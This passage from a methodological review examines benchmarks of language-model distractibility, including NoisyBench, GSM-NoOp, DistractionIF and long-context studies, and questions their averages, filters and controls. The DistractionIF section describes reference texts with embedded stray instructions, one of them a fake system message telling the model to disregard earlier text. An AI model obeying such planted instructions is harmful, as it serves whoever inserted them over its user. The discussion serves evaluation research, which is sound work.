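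The other task is a set of logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. In the natural set-up, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. The decline appeared across grid sizes, including the largest grids, which contain no distracting clues, so distractors cannot explain all of it. In the controlled set-up, several models improved with more reasoning.

### NoisyBench and its averages

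NoisyBench, by Lee and colleagues, covers a much wider range of tasks and is the source of the Gemini 2.5 Pro results at the start. It has eleven datasets. Three test retrieval (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), three test reasoning (BBEH-Mini, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond), three test alignment (questions about self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias), and in the other two an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. Each of the 2,766 items appears in four conditions: clean, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative.

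The retrieval sets came with their own hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. It then checked that each one neither changed the answer nor gave it away, which removed 2.7% of the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the seven models tested, so its results may not be strictly comparable with the others.

The abstract reports a performance drop of up to 80%. That figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, or by 80.6%. The average is a harmonic mean,

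$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}},$$

in which a score near zero can outweigh all the rest. This model scored 0.8 on the shop tasks, and that one score contributes 72% of the sum in the denominator. If it had been 1.7 instead, the average would have been 10.2 rather than 6.3.

Ordinary means of the same published scores look quite different:

| Model | Clean | Hard negative | Drop in points | Relative fall | Fall reported in the paper |
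|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 23.2 | 28.9% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 19.1 | 26.1% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 18.7 | 24.7% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 15.5 | 20.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.5 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 36.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 44.7% | 80.6% |

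The drops are still large, but no model collapses. The small DeepSeek model lost slightly fewer points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it had seemed to lose nearly everything. Its reported 64.2% fall with random documents shrinks in the same way, to about 25%.

The individual scores also need careful interpretation. Most are pass@k scores, which count an item as solved if at least one of $k$ tries is right, and $k$ is 8 where the original benchmark doesn't set it. A model that gets each item right half the time scores 99.6% on pass@8, and one that gets each right 30% of the time still scores 94.2%, so a 20-point drop per try appears as a drop of about 5 points. The customer-service sets instead count an item as solved only if all $k$ tries succeed. With four tries, a fall from 90% to 80% per try becomes a fall from 66% to 41%.

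Lee and colleagues also claim prominently that random text alone can cause misalignment, but the results they cite from BBQ, the social bias test, came from hard negatives, according to their own results table. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Other rows in the table support the claim better. An unrelated chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the survival instinct questions from 84.4 to 53.7, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 on the same questions with random documents and 90.6 with the chat history.

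### Whether tools make a model easier to distract

Lee and colleagues also gave their models tools, such as a search function and a calculator. These agents did better than the plain models on clean items and worse in all three distracted conditions. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trust tool output too readily, carry a wrong idea from one step into the next, and run further searches based on it. This fits what Rahman and colleagues found about mistakes in general, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

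Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, got a different result on school math problems. One of their distractors adds a similar person or object with its own numbers. These are the percentages of correct answers with and without it:

| Model | No tools, clean | No tools, distracted | Drop | Calculator, clean | Calculator, distracted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.2 | 89.2 | 4.0 | 75.4 | 76.6 | −1.2 |
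| Qwen3-4B | 91.0 | 81.4 | 9.6 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 89.4 | 4.6 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 3.8 |

The agents with a calculator scored much lower than the plain models on the problems with a distractor, but they were already far behind on the clean problems, and the distractor lowered their scores less. That may be because the agents were already failing many of the problems that the distractor would have made them get wrong. Still, comparing only the scores with the distractor would have suggested that tools make a model more distractible. To check whether they do, a tester needs scores with and without the distractor for both the agents and the plain models.

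Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents the text without distractors, which changed their accuracy by between −0.6 and 4.0 points. Replacing the calculator with one that returned nothing useful had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 mini scored 86.8% when it only had to write in the format for calling tools, 76.6% with a working calculator and 48.8% with the useless one. They attribute most of the loss to the tool-calling procedure itself, which they call a tool-use tax. Some of the loss could also come from using a broken tool.

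The two studies may be compatible. A calculator adds little for models that already solve over 90% of the problems, but many of the NoisyBench tasks are harder, so tools can help more with them.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger agent study, tested 24 models. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.61 when the testers disturbed its tools and to 0.72 when they disturbed the user's messages. These figures mix distraction with other problems. The tool disturbances include irrelevant text and misleading signals, but also failed calls, missing data and false facts. A language model wrote the disturbances, using a prompt tuned to hurt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Even so, o3's score fell only from 0.70 to 0.57. To measure the effect of distraction alone, a tester would have to run the irrelevant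 text separately.

### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open-weight models. Changing the prompt helped little overall, and training on worked examples usually made things worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training, generally did better. But a model can also earn a reward for the final answer by guessing or remembering it, so they added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning. A second model checks that passage against a reference. In the Marlow task, the agent would earn this reward for picking out the unpaid invoices and a separate one for the right total.

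Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the answer reward alone raised its ordinary mean with hard negatives from 26.8 to 39.7, and training with both rewards raised it to 42.4, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper gives no scores without distractors for this comparison, so the model may have become better at the tasks generally rather than less distractible.

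The published scores don't support the largest gain reported for Qwen3-4B. The paper gives its average with random documents as 35.7 before training and 55.5 after training with both rewards, an improvement of 55.4%. But the harmonic mean of the eleven published scores after training is 44.7, which makes the improvement 25%. The 35.7 is also in doubt, because the untrained model scored 18.7 on the AIME mathematics problems with random documents here but 60.0 in the main comparison, although the paper describes the same model in both places.

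### Stray instructions in reference text

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle instruction-like text, using a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each item has one task from the user and a reference text containing three stray instructions. In one example, the user asks for the names, places and times in a report on a server failure. Comments in the report ask for lines of at most 15 characters, a numbered list, and Python code that follows a style guide. The commenters were addressing their colleagues, so the model should ignore these requests and just extract the details.

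The items come in three formats: task and text in one message, text first and task in a later message, or task in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). GPT-4o judges each response on five yes-or-no criteria, one for the task, one for each stray instruction and one for the format. The tested model passes only if its response meets all five.

The main finding is that, with reasoning mode off, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (235 billion parameters) passed 37.6% of the items on average, while the smallest (0.6 billion) passed 66.0%. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models can be less robust because they are more likely to treat any request as meant for them. Proprietary frontier models generally scored higher, so greater capability does not simply lower the score, and these results don't settle whether size matters more widely.

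The evidence for distraction would be stronger if each item also had a version without the stray instructions. A model might put names and places in a numbered list anyway, and so fail the server item without having followed the comment. Larger models may also simply format their answers more. The all-or-nothing score magnifies such differences. If the five criteria were independent and equally hard, a fall in the score from 66% to 38% would mean that success on each criterion fell from about 92% to 82%.

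Su and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The perplexity of distracted answers was 2.24 times that of correct ones for the 0.6-billion model and 1.30 times for the 32-billion model. They take this as a sign that larger models distinguish less sharply between the two. But Qwen3-235B wrote the distracted answers and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones, so the ratio may be lower for the larger Qwen models just because they are better at predicting text from the largest model in their family. Repeating the test with distracted answers from another model family would help show whether this is the reason.

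Turning on reasoning mode worsened the performance of the ordinary Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but improved that of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. One of those three has 30 billion parameters, nearly as many as the largest ordinary model, so total size alone can't explain the difference.

Su and colleagues also improved Qwen3-8B's results by training it on 2,000 single-message items, with a reward equal to the share of criteria it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% on single-message items, from 63.4% to 66.3% on two-message items, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its score on IFEval, a standard test of following explicit instructions, rose from 82.1 to 83.0, so it had not simply learned to disregard instructions. However, the same procedure generated the training and test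 items, so the model may have learned to recognize that style of comment.

The paper describes the stray instructions as harmless leftovers of ordinary work, but a few resemble deliberate attacks. One item interrupts a lighthouse story with a fake system message telling the model to disregard everything before it. Developers may have trained their models specifically to resist such commands, so a tester interested in everyday documents should score those items separately.

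## Checking that the added information is irrelevant

A changed answer is evidence of distraction only if the added fact leaves the correct answer alone. If a sensible reader could think that the fact matters, the tester may have changed the question without meaning to. The best-known dispute about this concerns GSM-NoOp, a set of school math problems with surplus facts. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used it to test 25 models. This is one of the problems, slightly reworded:

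> Clean version: Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picked twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have?
>
> Distracted version: Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picked twice as many as on Friday, but five of those were slightly small. How many kiwis does he have?

The intended answer to both is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

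### The original result

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. They called this set GSM-Symbolic. For GSM-NoOp, they added a statement to the same templates that seems relevant but changes nothing. (A "no-op" in programming is an instruction that does nothing.) GSM-Symbolic is therefore the natural clean version, and the scores in percent for some of the 2024 models are:

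| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The abstract reports drops of up to 65%. This seems to be the drop in percentage points for Phi-3 mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. Relative to its GSM-Symbolic score, the model's drop was 78%. The paper also lists the same GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp scores for Llama 3 8B as for its instruction-tuned version, which is probably a copying error.

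Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Training problems that mention a few unusual items often call for subtraction, so the models subtract. Similarly, the models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

Two further experiments seemed to support this. The prompt contained either eight solved versions of the same problem without the added clause, or eight different GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored their added clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better with either set of examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with the second, although some weaker models improved a lot with the first. The second experiment is more informative, because eight versions without the clause don't show what to do with it, and a reader might even conclude that the new clause is the point of the ninth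 problem.

The paper also claims that scores fall when only the names and numbers change, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran that comparison on 20 of the open-weight models and found a significant change in only eight. GSM-Symbolic also contains larger numbers than the original problems, and controlling for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. They did not examine GSM-NoOp, where chance is a poor explanation for the lower scores. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* finds that, compared with the original problems, only three of the 25 models do significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic, but all 25 do on GSM-NoOp. The models clearly changed their answers when information was added, and the dispute is about whether it was a mistake to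 change them.

### The pragmatic objection

People usually mention a fact because it matters. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners in a conversation therefore expect a remark to be relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it so. The blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) applies this idea to the kiwi question. If a friend asks the question in good faith, the remark about size suggests that undersized kiwis don't count, and 185 is a reasonable answer. People learn in school that they can't assume every fact in a test question is relevant.

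The post's author gave the problem to a free version of ChatGPT and warned it that the problem came from an intelligence test and could contain irrelevant information intended to mislead. ChatGPT answered 190 and labelled the remark about size irrelevant. This single response illustrates the objection but hardly tests it, since the problem was not also run without the warning for comparison.

The objection is stronger for some items than for others. A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so 190 is the better answer to Oliver's problem. But in the other two examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the surplus fact is part of the question. In one, the question is how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins *if* the buyers plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. The other lists the current prices of some school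 supplies, and the question is what Liam should pay now, *assuming* that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. Readers normally expect to use information introduced by words like "if" and "assuming".

Even so, the pragmatic objection doesn't apply to every error. In the inflation problem, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. The listed prices are explicitly today's, and the question is what Liam should pay today, so the problem can't sensibly be read as asking for last year's prices.

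### The 2026 re-test

In March 2026, researchers re-ran the experiment and tried to remove the ambiguous items. Since the original GSM-NoOp data were never public, they made their own in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a surplus numerical statement for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template. They showed it the three published examples as a guide to style. After they removed malformed items, 945 remained.
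2. GPT-5.5 labelled each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
3. They kept the 117 items (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 considered truly irrelevant.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same kind of prompt as in the original study. Before filtering, the drops were about as large as those from 2024. On the 117 items left after filtering, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

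The researchers concluded that the 2024 findings no longer describe frontier models. But the original study included GPT-4o, and the researchers tested the version that was current at the time of that study. Its drop disappeared too, so the filtering must explain the change, at least for that model. If their items resemble the original ones, distraction may not have caused much of the original drop.

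### What the filter removed

The resemblance is uncertain, and a similar drop is weak evidence for it because very different distractors can produce drops of the same size. The three published examples may also have led Claude Opus 4.6 to write unusually ambiguous statements, since two of the examples attach the added fact to the question with "if" or "assuming".

A more serious problem is that the filter may have removed the hardest distractors along with the ambiguous ones. These are some of the statements on each side:

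| Kept as truly irrelevant | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A bulk discount applies only to orders of at least 50 anchors, more than the problem involves | Three of Qasim's baskets turned out to be worth two points, not three |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February, and the question is about a later total | The items were on sale for €12 each last month |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The same bags held 8 kilograms each last season |

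The statement about Qasim's baskets plausibly changes the answer, so the filter correctly removed it. Last month's price and last season's weight are less clear. They seem no more relevant than Luis's days off in February, but each gives a second value for a quantity that the solution needs, which makes it a hard negative. The statement about siblings is much easier to ignore. If a filter removes hard negatives, the drop in accuracy will shrink even if the models are very distractible.

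Using language models as auditors makes the filter more likely to remove the items that models tend to get wrong. A model that would subtract the five small kiwis may, for the same reason, label the remark about them ambiguous. Scores on the remaining items then look good whether or not the errors on the removed items were reasonable.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 audit the statements, and it kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. They measured the agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

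$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two auditors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its own proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If one auditor kept 12.4% of the items at random and the other kept 36%, they would both keep 4.5% of the items and both remove 56.1%, so $p_e$ is about 0.61. The reported kappa was 0.32. If it refers to the choice between keeping and removing an item, the auditors agreed on about 73% of the items, which is not much better than the 61% expected by chance.

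But most of this disagreement is about how strict to be. Two auditors with such different totals can't reach a kappa above about 0.40, even if the more lenient one keeps every item the stricter one keeps. The kappa of 0.32 implies that Claude Opus 4.6 kept roughly 100 of GPT-5.5's 117 items, plus about 240 others. The drops were also statistically indistinguishable from zero on Claude's selection, which is useful evidence because it has about three times as many items. However, Claude also wrote the statements and was one of the three models tested, so it was hardly an independent judge.

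The small number of items also makes the result imprecise. For a model that solves about 95% of the 117 items, the margin of error is about 4 points in either direction, so a measured drop of 2 points could be a true drop of 6. The test can therefore rule out a 30-point drop on these items, but not a modest one. The clean scores also have to come from the same 117 problems. If the filter kept the easier problems, a clean score from the full set would be too low and make the drop look smaller than it is.

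The scoring rule could have affected the size of the drop in both studies. Like the original study, the re-test took the last number in the response as the answer. A response that ends "190 kiwis, including the 5 small ones" would therefore be scored as 5 instead of 190, and a model is more likely to add a remark like this when the problem contains an irrelevant fact. Reading a sample of the failed responses would show whether this happened often.

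### How people do on such problems

If most people answered 185 to the kiwi problem, it would be hard to call that answer a failure of reasoning, but neither study tested its items on people. The Standard's *Simple maths that stump AI* told readers who answered 190 that they had done as well as the average primary schoolchild. That may be true, but checking it would require testing schoolchildren.

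The closest human results come from problems with more obviously irrelevant numbers. The Dutch pupils in Hickendorff's study did about as well with surplus numbers as without them, on both one-step and two-step problems. In one two-step problem, Linda earns 37 euros a day for four days and then buys a box of 3 DVDs for 24 euros, and the pupils had to work out how much money she had left. However, Daroczy and colleagues report in their review of earlier research that extra information lowers pupils' accuracy.

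Adults also make some errors. In an online experiment, 205 undergraduates got 7.2% of multiplication problems and 10.9% of division problems wrong when the story included an irrelevant number, such as the number of fingernails a wristwatch model had painted. Error rates are probably higher among students in general, because the researchers excluded 40 people who solved fewer than half of the problems. The experiment also had no versions of the problems without the irrelevant numbers, so the rates don't show how many errors those numbers caused.

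The "but" before the five small kiwis gives readers a reason to use that number, and none of these surplus numbers comes with such a reason. The results show that many people can ignore a stray number, but they are weak evidence of how many would answer 190 to the kiwi problem.

Even a correct human answer may come from following a convention. Hickendorff describes a problem in which Brian lives 17 km from school, Sylvia lives 8 km from it, and pupils have to say how far apart they live. Experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9 because they have learned how school problems usually work, although Brian and Sylvia could live on opposite sides of the school. A person who answers 190 to the kiwi problem may have learned in similar lessons that remarks about size don't matter, so testers should ask people to explain their answers.

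### An audit procedure

The dispute over GSM-NoOp would be easier to settle if each item included a record of why the added fact was irrelevant and how people had interpreted it. A tester can produce this record in five steps.

1. Write down why the fact cannot matter. For the kiwis, the reason is that the question asks for a number of fruits and size doesn't change it. For the school supplies, it is that the listed prices are already today's. If nobody can write such a sentence, as with Qasim's baskets, the item has to go. The original answer must also remain the only correct one. *When History Lies* (2026), a test of tool-using agents with misleading histories, applies this standard to the agent's next action, with and without the added text. It helps to write down the answer a model would give if it used the fact (185 for the kiwis), so that the tester can count those errors later. When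 a program builds the problem from a graph, as Yang and colleagues did, or a theorem prover checks it, the construction itself supplies the reason.

2. Have people check the items independently. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a good model for this, an audit of 400 pairs of cases drawn at random from 6,913. Three reviewers judged each pair without seeing the expected result, any model's judgment or each other's answers. They learned what the edit was meant to do only after giving their first judgment, and discussed disagreements at the end. As with multi-hop questions, a second group should solve both versions, so that the tester can compare the human drop with the model's. Hickendorff gave pupils both kinds in separate booklets on different days, with the stories slightly changed so that they wouldn't recognize them.

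3. If there are too many items for people to read, screen them with a language model and have people check its decisions. *MoGround* (2026), a test of models that take both images and text, adds retrieved captions as distractors. A language model judged that 9.6% of them were not irrelevant: 5.8% stated a wrong answer and 3.7% gave away the right one. Captions of the second kind raise the distracted score and can hide a real drop. Two people then checked 250 items, and each found about 98% of the usable captions that the judge had kept to be irrelevant.

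A screening model can miss relevant text, so the check should concentrate on the riskiest items. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an audit of 100 pairs, each made up of a document and a search query. In half of them, the query was the one the document matched best, where a hidden answer is most likely. The auditor, a Claude model, found no distractor that was actually relevant. But with only 50 of these risky pairs checked, the true rate among such pairs could still be almost 6%, above the 5% limit set in advance. The paper also acknowledges that the result depends on how well its only auditor spots relevant documents.

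4. Report the results before and after filtering. The report should give the drop on all the items, on those that passed and on those that failed, each time with the clean score on the same problems. Results from both a strict and a lenient filter are more informative than either alone. To see whether the filter has mostly removed the hard distractors, the tester can sort the items by type first. If the strict filter removes nearly every outdated price and keeps nearly every remark about siblings, the two sets don't differ only in ambiguity. Comparing ambiguous and unambiguous outdated prices would be fairer.

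5. Vary an instruction that surplus facts may be present. The ICLR Blogposts analysis suggested telling models that not all the information might be relevant, and this tests the pragmatic objection quite directly. The tester runs the clean and distracted versions with and without the instruction and compares the two drops. On GSM-IC, an instruction of this kind recovered less than a quarter of the points that Shi and colleagues' main model had lost. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) reports no consistent improvement for Llama 2 70B from a similar instruction, although accuracy rose by 10% to 12% when the model first extracted the relevant parts of the problem. These results may not carry over to GSM-NoOp, where the added clauses give the reader more reason to use them.

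The instruction could also make a model ignore facts that it needs. To catch this, the tester can add a third version of each problem in which a similar clause does matter, such as "but he threw five of those away", which makes 185 the right answer. A model that answers 190 to both the small-kiwi and discarded-kiwi versions is only skipping the clause. If the instruction removes the drop in accuracy and the model still subtracts the discarded kiwis, the pragmatic explanation becomes much more convincing. If most of the drop remains despite the instruction, and people solve the same problems easily, distraction is the better explanation.

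## Separating distraction from length, position and chance

Adding an irrelevant fact to a prompt makes it longer and moves the needed facts further from the start or from the question, and the model may treat the added fact as a second task. Some answers would also change if the tester reran the clean version. To attribute a drop in performance to the distractor's content, a tester needs a comparison that matches the distracted version more closely than the clean version does.

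| What else may have changed | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Neutral filler with the same number of tokens |
| Position of the needed facts | The filler goes exactly where the distractor was |
| Presence of certain words | The distractor's own words in scrambled order |
| Presence of fluent text on a similar subject | A mismatched distractor, taken from another item |
| Number of tasks | A second task with no misleading content |
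| Random variation | Another run of the clean version |

The simplest way to control length and position is to start with a prompt that already contains filler and replace some of it with the distractor. If a tester adds text instead, the needed facts can stay the same distance from the start, the same distance from the question, or at the same percentage depth, but not all three.

### Four captions of equal length

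*MoGround* shows how to use such controls. One of its items is a painting with the question of what colour the flag on the mast is. The caption is about scenes from Greek mythology and doesn't mention the flag. The researchers gave seven open-weight models the picture with its own caption, then replaced the caption with each of three controls of the same length. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the picture alone. These are the average percentages of those answers that became wrong:

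| Added text | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| The picture's own caption | 7.8% |
| The caption of another picture of the same type | 5.8% |
| The picture's own caption with the words scrambled | 5.6% |
| A bland sentence, repeated to fill the space | 3.6% |

Nearly half of the real caption's effect also appears with the bland sentence, which has nothing to do with any picture. Only about 2 points depend on the caption being about this particular picture. The content does matter, since the real caption had the largest effect and the bland sentence the smallest in all seven models. But a comparison with the picture alone would have more than doubled the content's apparent effect in some models. Random sampling can't explain the 3.6%, because the researchers always took the option with the highest probability. Apparently, any added text of that length can change a close decision.

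### Length without distraction

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) kept the task the same and varied the prompt length. One of their items states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and, in another paragraph, that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The model has to say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. As the prompts grew from about 250 to 3,000 tokens, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing scores 50% on true-or-false questions, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Some of that loss came from responses with no answer, which counted as wrong.

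Levy and colleagues used three kinds of padding: copies of the two needed paragraphs, paragraphs from other items, and extracts from books. Accuracy fell with length even when the padding was only copies, which contain nothing to distract the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with the copies than with irrelevant text, so relevance mattered too. The book extracts usually lowered accuracy more than the paragraphs from other items, which looked much more like the needed ones. This reverses the usual pattern for hard negatives, possibly because Levy and colleagues left out paragraphs that mentioned the same people, so the similar paragraphs never contained a competing answer.

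A model might do worse on long prompts just because it fails to find the facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by asking models to recite the problem as well as solve it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them had fallen by 24.2%. They then made the filler progressively less distracting for this model and for Mistral 7B:

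- With whitespace between the facts and the question, both models lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. Llama lost 48 points on adding up three numbers from a list of 50.
- With the whitespace moved to the front, so that the facts stood right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.
- With the filler masked, so that the models could not attend to it at all, the losses at 30,000 tokens ranged from 7.9 to 50 points.

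These results suggest that distraction doesn't cause every failure on long prompts, but they don't fully isolate the effect of length. Masking removes the filler's content but still leaves a large gap between the facts and the question. Moving the whitespace closes that gap, but the whitespace stays visible to the model. Both kinds of prompt are also very unlike ordinary text. On coding problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and only 19.4 with visible whitespace, which suggests that the masking itself may have hurt performance. The recitation was also a separate run, so a model that could recite the facts may still have failed to retrieve one while solving the problem.

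The larger commercial models lost less, with the exception of Claude. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school math and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on school math. Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple-choice questions. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably gave no usable answer to many of them. The Claude results need checking because the published table gives identical figures for two different tasks.

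Removing text is another way to separate length from content. Gao and colleagues started with two kinds of prompt, both 131,000 tokens long. In the first, 80% of the distractors were hard negatives, and they removed only hard negatives. In the second, 20% were hard negatives, and they removed only random passages. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both, although the share of hard negatives fell in the first and rose in the second. Accuracy differed clearly only at 27,000 tokens, where hard negatives made up 3% of the distractors in the first and 97% in the second. If they had tested only the first kind of prompt, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from removing hard negatives.

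The best-known study of length is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out the text a model should read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. It published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

In the main experiment, the needle is a piece of writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors are similar sentences, such as advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One distractor lowered the scores and four lowered them further. The drop grew with the length of the haystack, so a drop measured at one length may not hold at another. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

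Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extracts. This comparison can help someone decide whether to trim a chat history, but it changes length, position and distractors at once. Replacing the irrelevant chat with neutral filler would have helped to separate their effects.

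Varying the factors independently is better still. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) did this with logic puzzles for 22 reasoning models. Length was one of the main limits on performance, and the response to the proportion of distractors was U-shaped. A tester who tried only two proportions could have found harm, benefit or no effect, depending on which two.

### Position

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the start and end of a long text better than information in the middle, an effect that became known as "lost in the middle." If a tester adds a distractor that pushes the needed fact from the end into the middle, the score could fall because of the fact's new position alone.

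The effect of position varies with the model and the task. When Levy and colleagues kept the two needed paragraphs together, accuracy was often highest when they came at the end, and some models did worse when they were in the middle. But accuracy fell with length whether the paragraphs were at the start, middle or end, so position could not explain the whole decline. Accuracy fell especially sharply when irrelevant text separated the two paragraphs. Chroma tried a single needle in 11 positions and found no notable differences, whereas Bianchi and colleagues found that models did best with small needles when they were near the start.

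A tester can't assume that position has the same effect as in another test. If the distractor has to add text, it is worth running the test once with the distractor before the needed facts and once with it after them. If accuracy drops much more in one case than in the other, position is part of the explanation.

### A second task

Some distractors also give the model more to do. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, separated this from the effect of irrelevant text. They gave five models 400 olympiad mathematics problems in four ways: alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare, as the second turn of a chat that began with another problem, and together with a second problem to solve in the same response. These are the percentages of correct answers:

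| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 65.0 |

The second problem lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on average, compared with 5.7 for Shakespeare and 3.2 for the earlier turn. A distractor phrased as a question or a request could therefore lower accuracy mainly by giving the model more work. But on a set of science questions, gpt-oss-120b lost more accuracy after Shakespeare (20.7 points) than with a second problem (14.3).

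The Shakespeare extract also shortened the models' reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 tokens of reasoning per problem without the extract and 16,415 with it. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of a related model, they found only brief remarks that the extract was irrelevant and no sign that it had confused the model. Most of the reduction came after the model reached its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work. A drop in accuracy after adding irrelevant text may therefore come from skipped checks, so testers should record the length of the reasoning along with the answer.

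### Competing rules and facts out of order

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) compared five ways of making a prompt harder to read without changing the problem. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has three kinds of task: arithmetic word problems, chains of steps to trace ("Yomubu becomes Rodipu"), and analogies in which the model must work out how a short code changes. They wrote 200 problems of each kind for each of the five ways. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, partly because they also wanted to calculate a load score from the models' internal activity.

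A standard prompt contains ten problems, or five for the analogies, and the model has to answer only the one whose question comes again at the end. These are the average percentages of correct answers before and after each change:

| Change | Arithmetic | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 problem in the prompt to 50 (20 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 | 93.3 → 78.6 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Similar distractors instead of dissimilar ones | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
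| A second task: counting the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Statements shuffled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Statements shuffled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
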